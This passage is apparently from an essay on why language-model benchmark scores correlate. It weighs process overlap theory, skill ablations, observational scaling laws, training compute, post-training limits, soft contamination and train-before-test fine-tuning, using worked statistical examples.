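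Tredoux raises a different objection, to adding elements together. Hard problems have steps that depend on one another, so more elements won't help if they all apply to the same step or if nothing coordinates them. Thomson had denied that the combined effect of several elements had to be their sum, but his equation uses a sum, and a theory of problem-solving would need a better way to combine them.

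### Process overlap theory

In 2016 the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, a version of sampling that specifies the elements. Some are general processes, which many kinds of tasks need, and others are narrower processes for particular material, such as words or shapes. The general processes control attention and include keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and switching between tasks. In this theory, no single process is necessary for every question, so there is no general ability. In *What Is IQ?*, Kovacs and Conway therefore treat IQ as an index of several abilities, not a measure of their common cause.

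The theory also changes how the elements combine. Within one domain, a strong process can make up for a weak one. Across domains it can't, so a person has to meet the attention demands and the verbal demands of a question separately. In the simplified equation that Conway and colleagues used, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(G − b_g)) × 1/(1 + e^−(S − b_s))

G is the person's level on the general processes that the question uses, S is their level on the narrower ones, and the b terms are the difficulty of the two parts. If someone's attention just matches the question (G − b_g = 0) and their verbal skill is well above what it needs (S − b_s = 2), their chances of succeeding on the two parts are 0.50 and 0.88, so their chance of a correct answer is 0.44. Raising the verbal surplus from 2 to 4 lifts that chance only to 0.49, and more verbal skill can't raise it past 0.50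 because attention is the bottleneck.

Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 200 uncorrelated processes, 50 each for attention, reasoning, verbal and spatial ability. A verbal or spatial question drew on about six attention processes and 14 of its own kind, while a reasoning question drew on about 14 attention processes and six reasoning processes. The scores on nine tests formed three group factors with a general factor above them, and reasoning had the highest loading on it, as it tends to in real data. This improves on Thomson's unstructured pool, which gives only the general factor.

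Burt's objection still applies to it, though. Each simulated test had 100 questions, and each of the 50 attention processes had at least a 12% chance of being used in any given question. Nearly all of the processes therefore affected the total score on every test, and their sum worked much like a general ability even though no question used all of them.

Deary and colleagues have a related worry that the theory may only rename what it is supposed to explain, because psychologists identify attention processes with the same kinds of mental test that produce g. They also argue that one general limit on the brain could create the same bottleneck, much as a damaged cassette player spoils every tape. Measures of the brain's physical condition account for perhaps 10 to 20% of the variance in g, with the higher figure coming from older people. Kovacs and Conway accept that such influences exist,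 but Deary and colleagues complain that the two never say how much of g these influences leave for overlapping processes to explain.

The direct evidence from people is mostly unfavourable so far. In the simulation, three separate attention measures each predicted part of g, but when Conway and colleagues reanalysed three real data sets, only one measure did. They attributed this largely to flaws in the tasks, which never isolate a single process. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, tried to isolate the processes statistically in 237 young adults. For example, they separated people's ordinary speed from the extra time they need to name the ink colour of a mismatched colour word. The attention factors that remained had correlations between 0.02 and −0.22 with reasoning ability. General response time had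 stronger correlations, from −0.17 to −0.36, with slower people reasoning less well. Frischkorn and von Bastian conclude that these tasks share few processes with reasoning tests. Other attention processes might still matter, but the theory's defenders have not yet found them.

### Disabling skills to see which benchmarks need them

Human tests don't come with a list of the elements they use, but with a language model, researchers can at least disable part of the network and see which scores fall. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) did this for ten abilities and ten benchmarks. The abilities included deduction, everyday cause and effect, arithmetic, recalling facts and recalling details from a passage.

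For each ability, the researchers had an OpenAI model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They then estimated how much each adjustable number in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, mattered for answering them. To do this, they multiplied the number by its gradient, which measures how fast the model's error changes as that number changes, and ignored the sign of the result. They ranked the numbers in the network's feed-forward layers, which hold much of what it has learned, and set the top 1.024% to zero. They chose this fraction after trying values from 0.001% to 4.096%, because it was the smallest that clearly affected the intended ability without doing too much damage to others. This produced ten damaged copies of the model, one for each ability.

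They measured a benchmark's dependence on an ability as

impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − score from guessing)

If a model falls from 80% to 58% on a benchmark with four options per question, the impact is (80 − 58)/(80 − 25), or 0.40. Zero means that whatever the researchers disabled had no effect on the score. A negative value means that the damaged model did better.

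Every benchmark depended on more than one ability, and often not on the one its name suggests.

| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | What it depended on most | What mattered less |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | Recalling facts; relations between things in a passage | Arithmetic (moderate) |
| ARC-Challenge | Reasoning about school science | Analogies; working out a rule from examples | Recalling facts (minimal) |
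| LogiQA | Logical reasoning | Order of events in time; everyday cause and effect | Deduction (modest) |

HellaSwag, the test of continuing a scene, and MBPP, a set of short Python problems, drew on an especially wide range of abilities, while WinoGrande, the gap-filling test, drew on the narrowest. Kim and colleagues found that coding tests needed the broadest mixture overall, and they think this is why further training on one narrow domain improves coding scores only modestly. Sampling theory would also predict small gains, since narrow training can improve only a few of the many skills a coding test uses.

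The results support the idea that benchmarks share skills, but I wouldn't take the labels too literally.

Arithmetic problems depended heavily on recalling facts, while school science questions hardly did, the reverse of what their contents suggest. Kim and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks' names are misleading. Alternatively, the disabled numbers may do more than their label implies. All ten sets of questions were multiple-choice and came from the same OpenAI model, so numbers that help with reading a question or picking an option could have ranked highly for several abilities.

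The impact scores also measure dependence within a single network. A skill can create a correlation across models only if the models also differ in that skill.

### How much overlap the correlations would need

If every test uses the same share p of the elements, √(p × p) is p, so the correlation equals the share. The average correlation among Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests was 0.73, so each test would have to use about 73% of all the elements, and any two tests would have about 53% of the whole pool in common. If the shares are unequal, some tests would have to use even more of the elements. The test of algebra, statistics and econometrics had a loading of 0.96, so it would have to use 92% (0.96²) of the elements behind a set of tests that includes European history and health.

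That is hard to believe if the elements are things like knowing a date or a rule of algebra, but easier if most are broad skills, such as following a sentence or keeping track of several quantities, and the subject matter adds comparatively little.

Thomson's dice formula also allows a check that doesn't assume random shares. Two tests correlate most strongly when the larger one includes all of the smaller one's elements, and the correlation is then √(smaller/larger), where the sizes are numbers of elements. HellaSwag and WinoGrande correlated at 0.95 in Ilić and Gignac's data, which overlap alone could produce only if the smaller test had at least 90% as many elements as the larger. Yet Kim and colleagues found that HellaSwag had one of the broadest ability profiles and WinoGrande the narrowest. Their ten abilities are a crude way to count elements, but the difference in breadth suggests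 that something besides overlap is raising the correlation.

Very low correlations cause the opposite problem. Among the benchmarks Krakauer examined, the correlation between HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was only 0.04. If HumanEval used half of all the elements, MMLU-Pro would have to use about 0.3% of them, far too few for a long exam on many subjects. Few models had scores on both, so the low correlation may well be an accident of the small sample.

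Epoch AI calculated a broader set of correlations, using each benchmark's ranking of the models rather than raw scores, because raw scores flatten out as models approach 100%. The median over all pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. (Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in its summary and 15 in its description of the method.) The medians mentioned earlier, 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, come from sorting the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other".

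On the equal-shares reading, two mathematics benchmarks would share about 79% of their elements, and a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark would share about 68%. So two mathematics benchmarks would also share most of their common elements with a coding benchmark. Only about 11% of a benchmark's elements would be specific to its subject, and the remaining 21% would be specific to that one benchmark.

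The gap of 0.11 is rough. Benchmarks in the "other" category need not resemble one another, which probably lowers the within-category median and understates the gap. Some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common, and with five models, swapping two neighbours in one of two identical rankings lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90. Epoch AI's description of its method also gives the two medians in the opposite order from its summary, which looks like a mistake. BenchPress's results are consistent with the summary, however, since it predicted a model's mathematics scores about as well without any other mathematics scores as with them.

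### Reading and following instructions

Reading and following instructions are two obvious candidates for the skills that benchmarks share. Nearly every language model benchmark presents its tasks in words, including those on arithmetic and code. Kim and colleagues found that GSM8K depended more on understanding how things in a passage relate to each other than on arithmetic. Of the three factors that Burnell and colleagues found, comprehension was the most closely related to the other two.

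Following instructions matters because a model has to do what the question asks before its knowledge counts for anything. The usual marking program for GSM8K looks for a final number, and the one for HumanEval runs the code. A model that discusses the problem intelligently but never gives the number or the function scores nothing. (The same goes for handling answer formats such as multiple choice.)

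Suppose two models could each solve 80% of a set of mathematics problems and 60% of a set of programming problems. The first follows the question's instructions half the time and the second 90% of the time. If failures to follow instructions are unrelated to the difficulty of the problems, the first model will score 40% and 30%, and the second 72% and 54%. The second model looks better at both subjects, although the two are equally good at each. Following instructions is a bottleneck here, as attention is in process overlap theory.

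A skill that benchmarks share makes their scores correlate only if models differ in that skill. If both models in the example followed instructions 90% of the time, their scores would be identical. Reading short questions and following simple instructions probably explain more of the correlation among older and smaller models than among today's best ones, which rarely fail at either. No study has yet measured how much of the correlation between benchmarks comes from these two skills.

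### What happens if the elements themselves correlate

All these estimates of overlap assume that the elements vary independently from one model to another. Thomson's dice did, but the skills of AI models may not. Suppose two tests use n elements each and share none of them, and every pair of elements correlates slightly, at c. The correlation between the tests is then

r = nc / (1 + (n − 1)c)

With 100 elements per test and a c of 0.03, the correlation is 3/3.97, or 0.76, so two tests with no elements in common would correlate more strongly than Ilić and Gignac's tests did on average. This happens because adding up many elements cancels most of what is peculiar to each one and leaves their slight tendency to rise together.

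So the benchmarks may share far less than 73% of their skills. A modest overlap would be enough to produce the correlation if models that are better at one small skill also tend to be slightly better at the rest. Epoch AI's warning about release dates suggests that they do, because a wider span of dates raises the correlation without changing the benchmarks' questions or, presumably, the skills needed to answer them.

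## Training compute as the common driver

If a model that is better at one small skill tends to be slightly better at all the others, the simplest explanation would be that it had more training. Experiments support at least part of this. In one cited by Ilić and Gignac, Google trained its PaLM 2 model at four sizes, from 3.86 to 16.1 billion parameters, and gave each version 27 tests. Performance rose with size, though not in a straight line on every test. A larger network takes more compute to train on the same text, so more compute can clearly raise many scores together. It is less clear how much of the correlation compute explains among models from dozens of developers, who use different text and methods.

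### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size, its training data or its compute. Researchers usually fit one by training the same design several times at different sizes, which is expensive. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used 77 base models that were already public, drawn from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Meta's Llama 2 family, for example, has models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

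They estimated each model's training compute with a standard rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of words or word fragments in the training text. The smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion word fragments, which gives 8.4 × 10^22 operations.

Ruan and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and HumanEval. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Two equations connect these components to scores and to compute:

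x_im ≈ γ_i1 S_m1 + γ_i2 S_m2 + γ_i3 S_m3

S_mk ≈ θ_fk log C_m + ν_fk

In the first equation, the score of model m on benchmark i is a weighted sum of the model's positions on the three components. In the second, each component rises by a fixed amount whenever compute grows tenfold. That amount, θ_fk, and the starting level, ν_fk, are specific to the model family f. So families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability and in which abilities they gain from it.

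In an invented example, model family A has a general component of log₁₀ C − 22, so a model trained with 10^23 operations scores 1.0. Family B is trained on cleaner text and has a general component of log₁₀ C − 21.5, so a model trained with the same compute scores 1.5. Family A would need 10^23.5 operations, or about 3.2 times as much compute, to reach 1.5. Ruan and colleagues use this kind of conversion to put all their models on one scale, which measures how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match each one.

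Within each model family that could be checked properly, a straight line relating the first component to log compute had an R² above 0.9, meaning that it accounted for more than 90% of the variance. These families include some with unusual training text, such as BLOOM, which is multilingual, and StarCoder, which specialises in code. The linear relationship generally held for the other two components too.

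An R² of 0.9 is weaker evidence when a family has only a few models, as most do. For example, three models evenly spaced in log compute with scores of 20, 41 and 90 give an R² of 0.95, even though the points don't lie on a line. The consistency across many families is better evidence than any one fit. It suggests that compute is the main reason scores rise together within a family, which is unsurprising because the developer changed little else between models.

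Across families, raw compute was a much worse predictor. Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to the 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted how the other 30 would do on unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For arithmetic tasks such as three-digit subtraction, they fitted the equations to even smaller models. Predictions from the components were accurate, while predictions from compute had much larger errors. The components also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, although OpenAI has never published its training compute.

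These predictions are therefore not evidence that compute causes the correlations. A third equation produces them, and compute doesn't appear in it:

log(y_m / (1 − y_m)) ≈ β_1 S_m1 + β_2 S_m2 + β_3 S_m3 + α

Here y_m is the model's score on the new task as a fraction between 0 and 1, and the left-hand side stretches that range so that a straight line can fit it. Everything on the right-hand side comes from other benchmark scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) later tested methods that predict the first component from an input such as compute or release date, then predict agent scores from that component. Like BenchPress, such a forecast can work whether or not the component is a real ability.

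### One ability or many at once

The claim that compute explains the correlation can mean two things. More compute might improve a model's general ability, which in turn improves its performance in mathematics, programming and history. Or more compute might improve performance in each of the three directly, with no general ability in between and no effect of one on another.

As equations, the first diagram is

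g = a log C + u

x_i = l_i g + e_i

where u is everything besides compute that affects the general ability. The second diagram is

x_i = b_i log C + e_i

If each b_i equals a times l_i, the two diagrams predict the same rise in every score as compute grows, so a chart of scores against compute can't distinguish them, however many models it includes.

The two diagrams have different implications for models with the same compute. In the first, u still varies and affects every score, so the scores still correlate. In the second, the correlation disappears. But this comparison tests only the simplest version of the second diagram, in which compute is the only shared input. If there is another, such as cleaner training text that improves mathematics, programming and history separately, scores will correlate at equal compute without any general ability.

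To tell the diagrams apart, a developer could run the experiment suggested earlier, extra training on mathematics alone, with two more models for comparison. All three would start with the same training on mixed text. The first would get no further training, the second would get much more compute on mixed text, and the third would get the same extra compute on mathematics, with some of the old text kept in so that it doesn't lose its earlier abilities. If the third model also improved in history and programming, that would favour the first diagram, while improvement only in mathematics would favour the second, unless the extra training had failed to improve the general ability.

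StarCoder and the other specialised families are a rough version of this experiment, but their developers changed too many other things for a clean comparison.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes something close to the first diagram. He argues that the many methods used to build AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large collection of text. On this view, the general ability would be prediction itself, and the pretraining loss would measure it.

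The loss is an average over a large amount of text. It would fall in the same way whether a model became separately better at predicting algebra, Python and French history or improved at a single ability underlying all three. A close link between loss and benchmark scores would therefore fit either explanation.

### How much correlation remains at equal size

A partial correlation estimates how strongly two tests would correlate among models of the same size. Let r_12 be the correlation between the tests, and r_1s and r_2s their correlations with size. Then

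r_12·s = (r_12 − r_1s r_2s) / √((1 − r_1s²)(1 − r_2s²))

The numerator subtracts the part of the correlation that size accounts for. The denominator rescales the result, because the scores vary less once size is held constant.

Ilić and Gignac's tests correlated with each other at 0.73 on average, and model size correlated at 0.54 with their general factor. To illustrate, suppose that each of two tests also correlates at 0.54 with size. Their partial correlation, controlling for size, is then (0.73 − 0.54²) / (1 − 0.54²), or 0.62, so most of the original correlation remains. If size instead affects the tests only through the general factor, a test with the average loading of 0.81 would correlate with size at 0.81 × 0.54, or 0.44, and the partial correlation between two such tests would be 0.67.

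The table shows how strongly a common driver would have to correlate with both tests to account for more of the 0.73.

| Correlation of the driver with each test | Correlation that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.03 |

To remove the correlation completely, the driver would need a correlation of √0.73, or about 0.85, with each test.

Size falls well short of that, but it is a poor stand-in for compute. Training a 7-billion-parameter network on 15 trillion word fragments would take 7.5 times the compute used for the smallest Llama 2, which is the same size. Holding size constant therefore leaves large differences in compute, and some of the remaining 0.62 must come from those differences. Nobody has published the same calculation with good compute figures for a sample as varied as Ilić and Gignac's.

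Kearns did a similar calculation on real scores, again controlling for model size. He used the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public table of test results, on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and reasoning problems. For each task he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the logarithm of the number of parameters. The curve explained 52% of the variance in a task about humorous misspellings of artist and movie names, but only 12% in one about working out who is lying. He then correlated the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted scores, across tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative.

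By the formula above, we would get a drop from 0.64 to 0.48 if size correlated at about 0.55 with every task, so the illustration with 0.54 isn't far from what happens in practice. Size explains some of the positive manifold, but a good deal of it remains when size is held constant.

### Putting size into the factor model

Kearns thinks that the general factor in earlier studies is mostly model size in disguise. Factor analysis looks for whatever makes the scores vary together, and nobody had told it about size, so it may have found size and labelled it an ability. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, adds size as a cause of the abilities:

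f_kj = w_k log n_j + u_kj

x_ij = l_i1 f_1j + l_i2 f_2j + … + e_ij

Model j has n_j parameters. Each of its abilities, f_kj, depends partly on size and partly on other things (u_kj), and each score depends on the abilities plus something specific to the task. The link between size and abilities resembles a scaling law, and the link between abilities and scores is an ordinary factor model. Kearns used five abilities and transformed the scores before fitting to allow for guessing and for scores flattening out near 100%.

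He compared four versions, with and without size and with and without the stretching.

| | Stretched scores, no size | Stretched scores, with size |
|---|---|---|
| Index of fit (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| Shares of the three largest factors | 41%, 37%, 14% | 41%, 36%, 14% |

AIC is a measure that improves when a statistical model makes the data more probable and worsens with each extra number the model has to estimate. The version that included size did better on AIC and on BIC, a stricter measure, but slightly worse on the absolute measures of fit. The AIC result is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because the version with size had information that the other lacked. Nobody disputes that size predicts scores to some degree, so that version should make the observed scores more probable.

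Kearns's strongest claim is that size shows the general factor to be "illusory". With ordinary scores and no size, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks had in common, while the largest factor in the structured capabilities model explained only 41%. But size had almost nothing to do with this drop, because the version with stretched scores and no size, in the last row of the table, produced nearly the same factors as the structured capabilities model. Stretching the scores broke up the dominant factor, perhaps because some tasks only start to improve in large models, which a straight-line method handles badly. The new factors may also correlate with one another, so there could still be something general behind them.

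The other competing method was Ruan and colleagues'. Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the bottom 80% of scores on the omitted task to predict the top 20%.

| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Principal components (Ruan and colleagues' method) | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

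The structured capabilities model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the improvement came from a single task, which involves working out when someone could have done something. The gap between the first two rows and the third matters more here. Scores on other tasks predicted a model's missing score far better than its size did, so models of the same size differ in ways that carry over from task to task.

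Kearns says that his statistical model is observational and can't establish causes. It also includes model size but not training compute, so the differences that carry over could partly reflect how long the AI models were trained.

### What compute allows after post-training

Most models on such leaderboards have been post-trained, and many share a base model. Hundreds of models built on one base model have the same pretraining compute but very different scores. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at the best scores at a given amount of pretraining compute instead of the average. They used about 5,000 existing sets of results and tested more than 2,000 further models, covering releases up to March 2026.

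For each benchmark they estimated a boundary that 98% of models should fall below:

q(z) = y_0 + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is log₁₀ of pretraining compute, y_0 is the lowest level of the curve, and L is how far it can rise above that. The other two parameters set where the curve rises and how steeply. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundary holds over time by fitting it to models from one period and checking it on models from the next. If 5% of the newer models score above a boundary that only 2% should exceed, the error is three percentage points.

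| Benchmark | Boundary at 10^24 operations | Did it hold for newer models? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 82.8% | Mostly |
| BIG-Bench Hard (puzzles and reasoning) | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 53.9% | No, it kept rising |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% | Yes |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Yes |

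On the four benchmarks marked "Yes", the error stayed within two percentage points. On these benchmarks, a developer's compute sets a fairly stable limit on what post-training can achieve. In mathematics, newer models exceed the old limit without more pretraining compute.

The study also found that base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. Post-training adds little to what a model knows about exam subjects, but a lot to how well it solves hard problems or follows instructions exactly. Base models trained with more compute quite often scored lower than those trained with less. The boundary after post-training rose much more steadily with compute. The fitted curve can't fall by design, but the pattern in the scores also supports a steadier rise.

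If the highest achievable score on every benchmark rises with compute, any sample of models with a wide range of compute will show a positive manifold. But compute leaves much of the variation below that limit unexplained. Even for predicting the limit on newer models, using compute reduced the error by only about a fifth compared with using one fixed limit for all models. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that compute is the only driver, and they treat it as a practical quantity for planning. If some developers are better at post-training in general, scores will still correlate across benchmarks among models with equal compute, and giving all of those models the same preparation before the test should weaken that correlation.

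### Better algorithms and the limits of compute

Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 further weaken the link between compute and scores. Kaplan says loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds later, as in the jump from GPT-4o to o1 at almost the same loss. According to Kaplan's numbers in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), o3 also had nearly the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 149 on Anthropic's index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

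GPT-4.5 fits worst with the idea that prediction is the general ability. Its loss was clearly lower than o3's, about 0.876 compared with about 0.90, but it scored only 137. Faisal quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to set a lower bound on capabilities but no upper bound. A general ability could still exist, but reinforcement learning would have to be able to raise it without changing the loss.

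Algorithms have also changed how much a given amount of compute achieves. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that much of the recent rise in capability came from better algorithms, which let models do more with the same compute or less, according to a Taiwanese press report, 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Faisal summarizes Kaplan's post as saying that algorithmic progress has outpaced the growth of compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's limit of 10^26 operations for most of its 2026 models includes post-training. A reply points out that because the limit covers only "most" models, the largest could have used more.

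OpenAI's pretraining loss figures are hard to explain by compute alone. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss on text from its own codebase has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Over a limited range, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by roughly the same amount. So if compute had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow about 3^7-fold, or more than 2,000-fold, a year to match the new trend. A steady increase in compute could not account for the acceleration, though a single jump to much larger models could account for some of it.

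Compute and algorithms are hard to separate completely. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large models more than small ones. In his made-up example, a new network design has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by 4 at 10^25. In Ruan and colleagues' equation, this would make a model family's line about 11% steeper, because five tenfold increases in compute would have the effect of about 5.6. Part of the gain would be due to the algorithm and part to having enough compute to benefit from it.

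Compute could still be the explanation if it is adjusted for efficiency, so that models differ in effective compute. Ruan and colleagues make this adjustment by converting to Llama 2 compute, but they calculate that number from the benchmark scores, as a rescaled combination of the components. Because the number summarizes the scores, it can't explain why they correlate. An independent measure of efficiency would have to come from the training itself, for example from experiments that change one part of the training method and keep compute fixed.

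Such experiments would also have to report each subject separately. Anthropic's index combines many benchmarks into one number, so a rise from 127 to 149 could mean that reinforcement learning improved every subject, or that it improved mathematics and programming greatly and history hardly at all. Improvement in every subject would add to the positive manifold, while such uneven improvement could weaken it.

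## Giving every model the same preparation: the train-before-test experiment

Developers differ in how thoroughly they prepare their models for tests, which could explain some of the correlation that compute doesn't. A company that trains its models on huge numbers of exam questions may raise their scores on exam-style benchmarks in every subject. But when researchers gave many models the same preparation before comparing them, the correlation grew stronger. It should have weakened if differences in preparation had been producing it.

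Preparation here mostly means training on the test task, which is training on material that resembles a benchmark, such as other multiple-choice exams or other arithmetic word problems. This differs from contamination, in which the benchmark's own questions get into the training data. Developers try to avoid contamination, but training on the test task is normal practice.

### How preparation can create a correlation or hide one

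Preparation affects the correlation between scores only if some models get more of it than others. If every developer trained on the same history questions and every model gained 10 points from them, the differences between models would stay the same. Overlap between developers' training data therefore doesn't make scores correlate by itself.

Suppose that models' abilities on two tests correlate at r_a, and that the amounts they gain from preparation on the two tests correlate at r_p. Let v be the variance that preparation adds to each score, as a fraction of the variance due to ability. If preparation is unrelated to ability, the correlation between the scores is

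r = (r_a + v r_p) / (1 + v)

This is a weighted average of the two correlations. Suppose r_a is 0.80 and v is 0.6. If developers who prepare for one test prepare equally for the other, r_p is 1 and the scores correlate at 1.4/1.6, or 0.88. If how much they prepare for one test is unrelated to how much they prepare for the other, r_p is 0 and the scores correlate at 0.50. Equal preparation would lower the correlation to 0.80 in the first case and raise it to 0.80 in the second.

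### Why newer models seemed better

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split them at November 2023, around when developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instructions and worked answers to the pretraining text. For each benchmark they fitted the equation

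A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is its training compute, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches c_e, then rises linearly with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned (trained further) every model on the same material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Older models gained much more from the extra training than newer ones did, as we would expect if the newer models had already had similar training.

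They also produced the lead artificially by fine-tuning older models on this material. The fine-tuned models beat untouched older models by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and a further round of training for both groups removed the difference. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the newer models' lead, because on two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the lead depended on the question format. It was almost zero under the usual scoring but rose to 11 or 12 points when the same questions were presented with lettered options, as in MMLU.

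Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and eventually everyone did it.

The method assumes that extra practice eventually stops helping. Otherwise, a model that started with more practice would still be ahead after every model received the same additional amount. The method worked less well on harder benchmarks. The newer models' lead shrank only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on hard competition mathematics. One reason may be that the practice questions were too different from the tests. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. On a version of MMLU-Pro with four options, the lead shrank from 4.9 points to 1.6.

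Newer models were better prepared for both MMLU and GSM8K. In a sample that mixes old and new models, this difference in preparation would make the two scores correlate.

### Contamination that helps on only one benchmark

Other preparation is much narrower. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are passages that pose a test problem in different words or contain the key to solving it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, the set of short Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. Developers usually filter out test problems by matching strings of text, but no single filter of this kind removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

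Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, the test of reasoning about long stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points both on those questions and on the half it had not seen. The gain on unseen questions was still 10 to 11 points when duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, which they estimate is the natural rate. However, the gains mostly did not carry over to similar benchmarks. The evidence for this is weaker for MuSR, because the comparison test, a set of detective puzzles, was so hard that Olmo 3 scored little better than chance.

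If preparation raised a model's score by 10 points on one benchmark and not at all on a related one, it would usually weaken the correlation between the two. Preparation would strengthen the correlation only if the same models were contaminated for both benchmarks. Only an experiment with many benchmarks can show which effect is larger.

### Fine-tuning 61 models on 24 benchmarks

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports this experiment on 61 base and instruction-tuned models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters each. The 24 benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, general questions, science, mathematics and medicine, and each had at least 1,000 training examples separate from its test set.

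The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of every model for every benchmark, which made 1,464 copies. Each copy went through its benchmark's training examples (at most 50,000) five times. They tried three learning rates, which control how large each adjustment is, and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. They then tested each copy on its benchmark, which gave a new ranking of the models on every benchmark, and measured how well different benchmarks' rankings agreed before and after fine-tuning.

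To compare rankings they used Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of models and asks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The four models in the invented table from the first section form six pairs. The mathematics and programming rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one (A and B), so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The programming and general knowledge rankings agree on four and disagree on two, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and −1 means opposite rankings.

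Fine-tuning raised the average tau between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. On average, two benchmarks had disagreed about which model was better in 24% of model pairs, and after fine-tuning they disagreed in 12%. Tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The two exceptions both involve Social IQA, a test about everyday social situations, whose tau fell with CommonsenseQA and with a mathematics test.

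Kendall's tau is usually smaller than an ordinary correlation. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a tau of 0.52 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.73, and 0.76 to about 0.93. The starting point was therefore typical, since 0.73 is also the average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found among their 12 tests.

This is strong evidence that shared preparation doesn't produce the positive manifold. By the formula above, if equalising preparation raises the correlation, then preparation was less correlated across benchmarks than ability was. A rise from 0.73 to 0.93 would fit preparation that is uncorrelated between benchmarks and varies 27% as much as ability, but it would also fit preparation that correlates at 0.4 and varies 61% as much. So newer models could well have been better prepared for several tests at once, as the MMLU and GSM8K results suggest, even though differences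 in preparation lowered the correlations overall.

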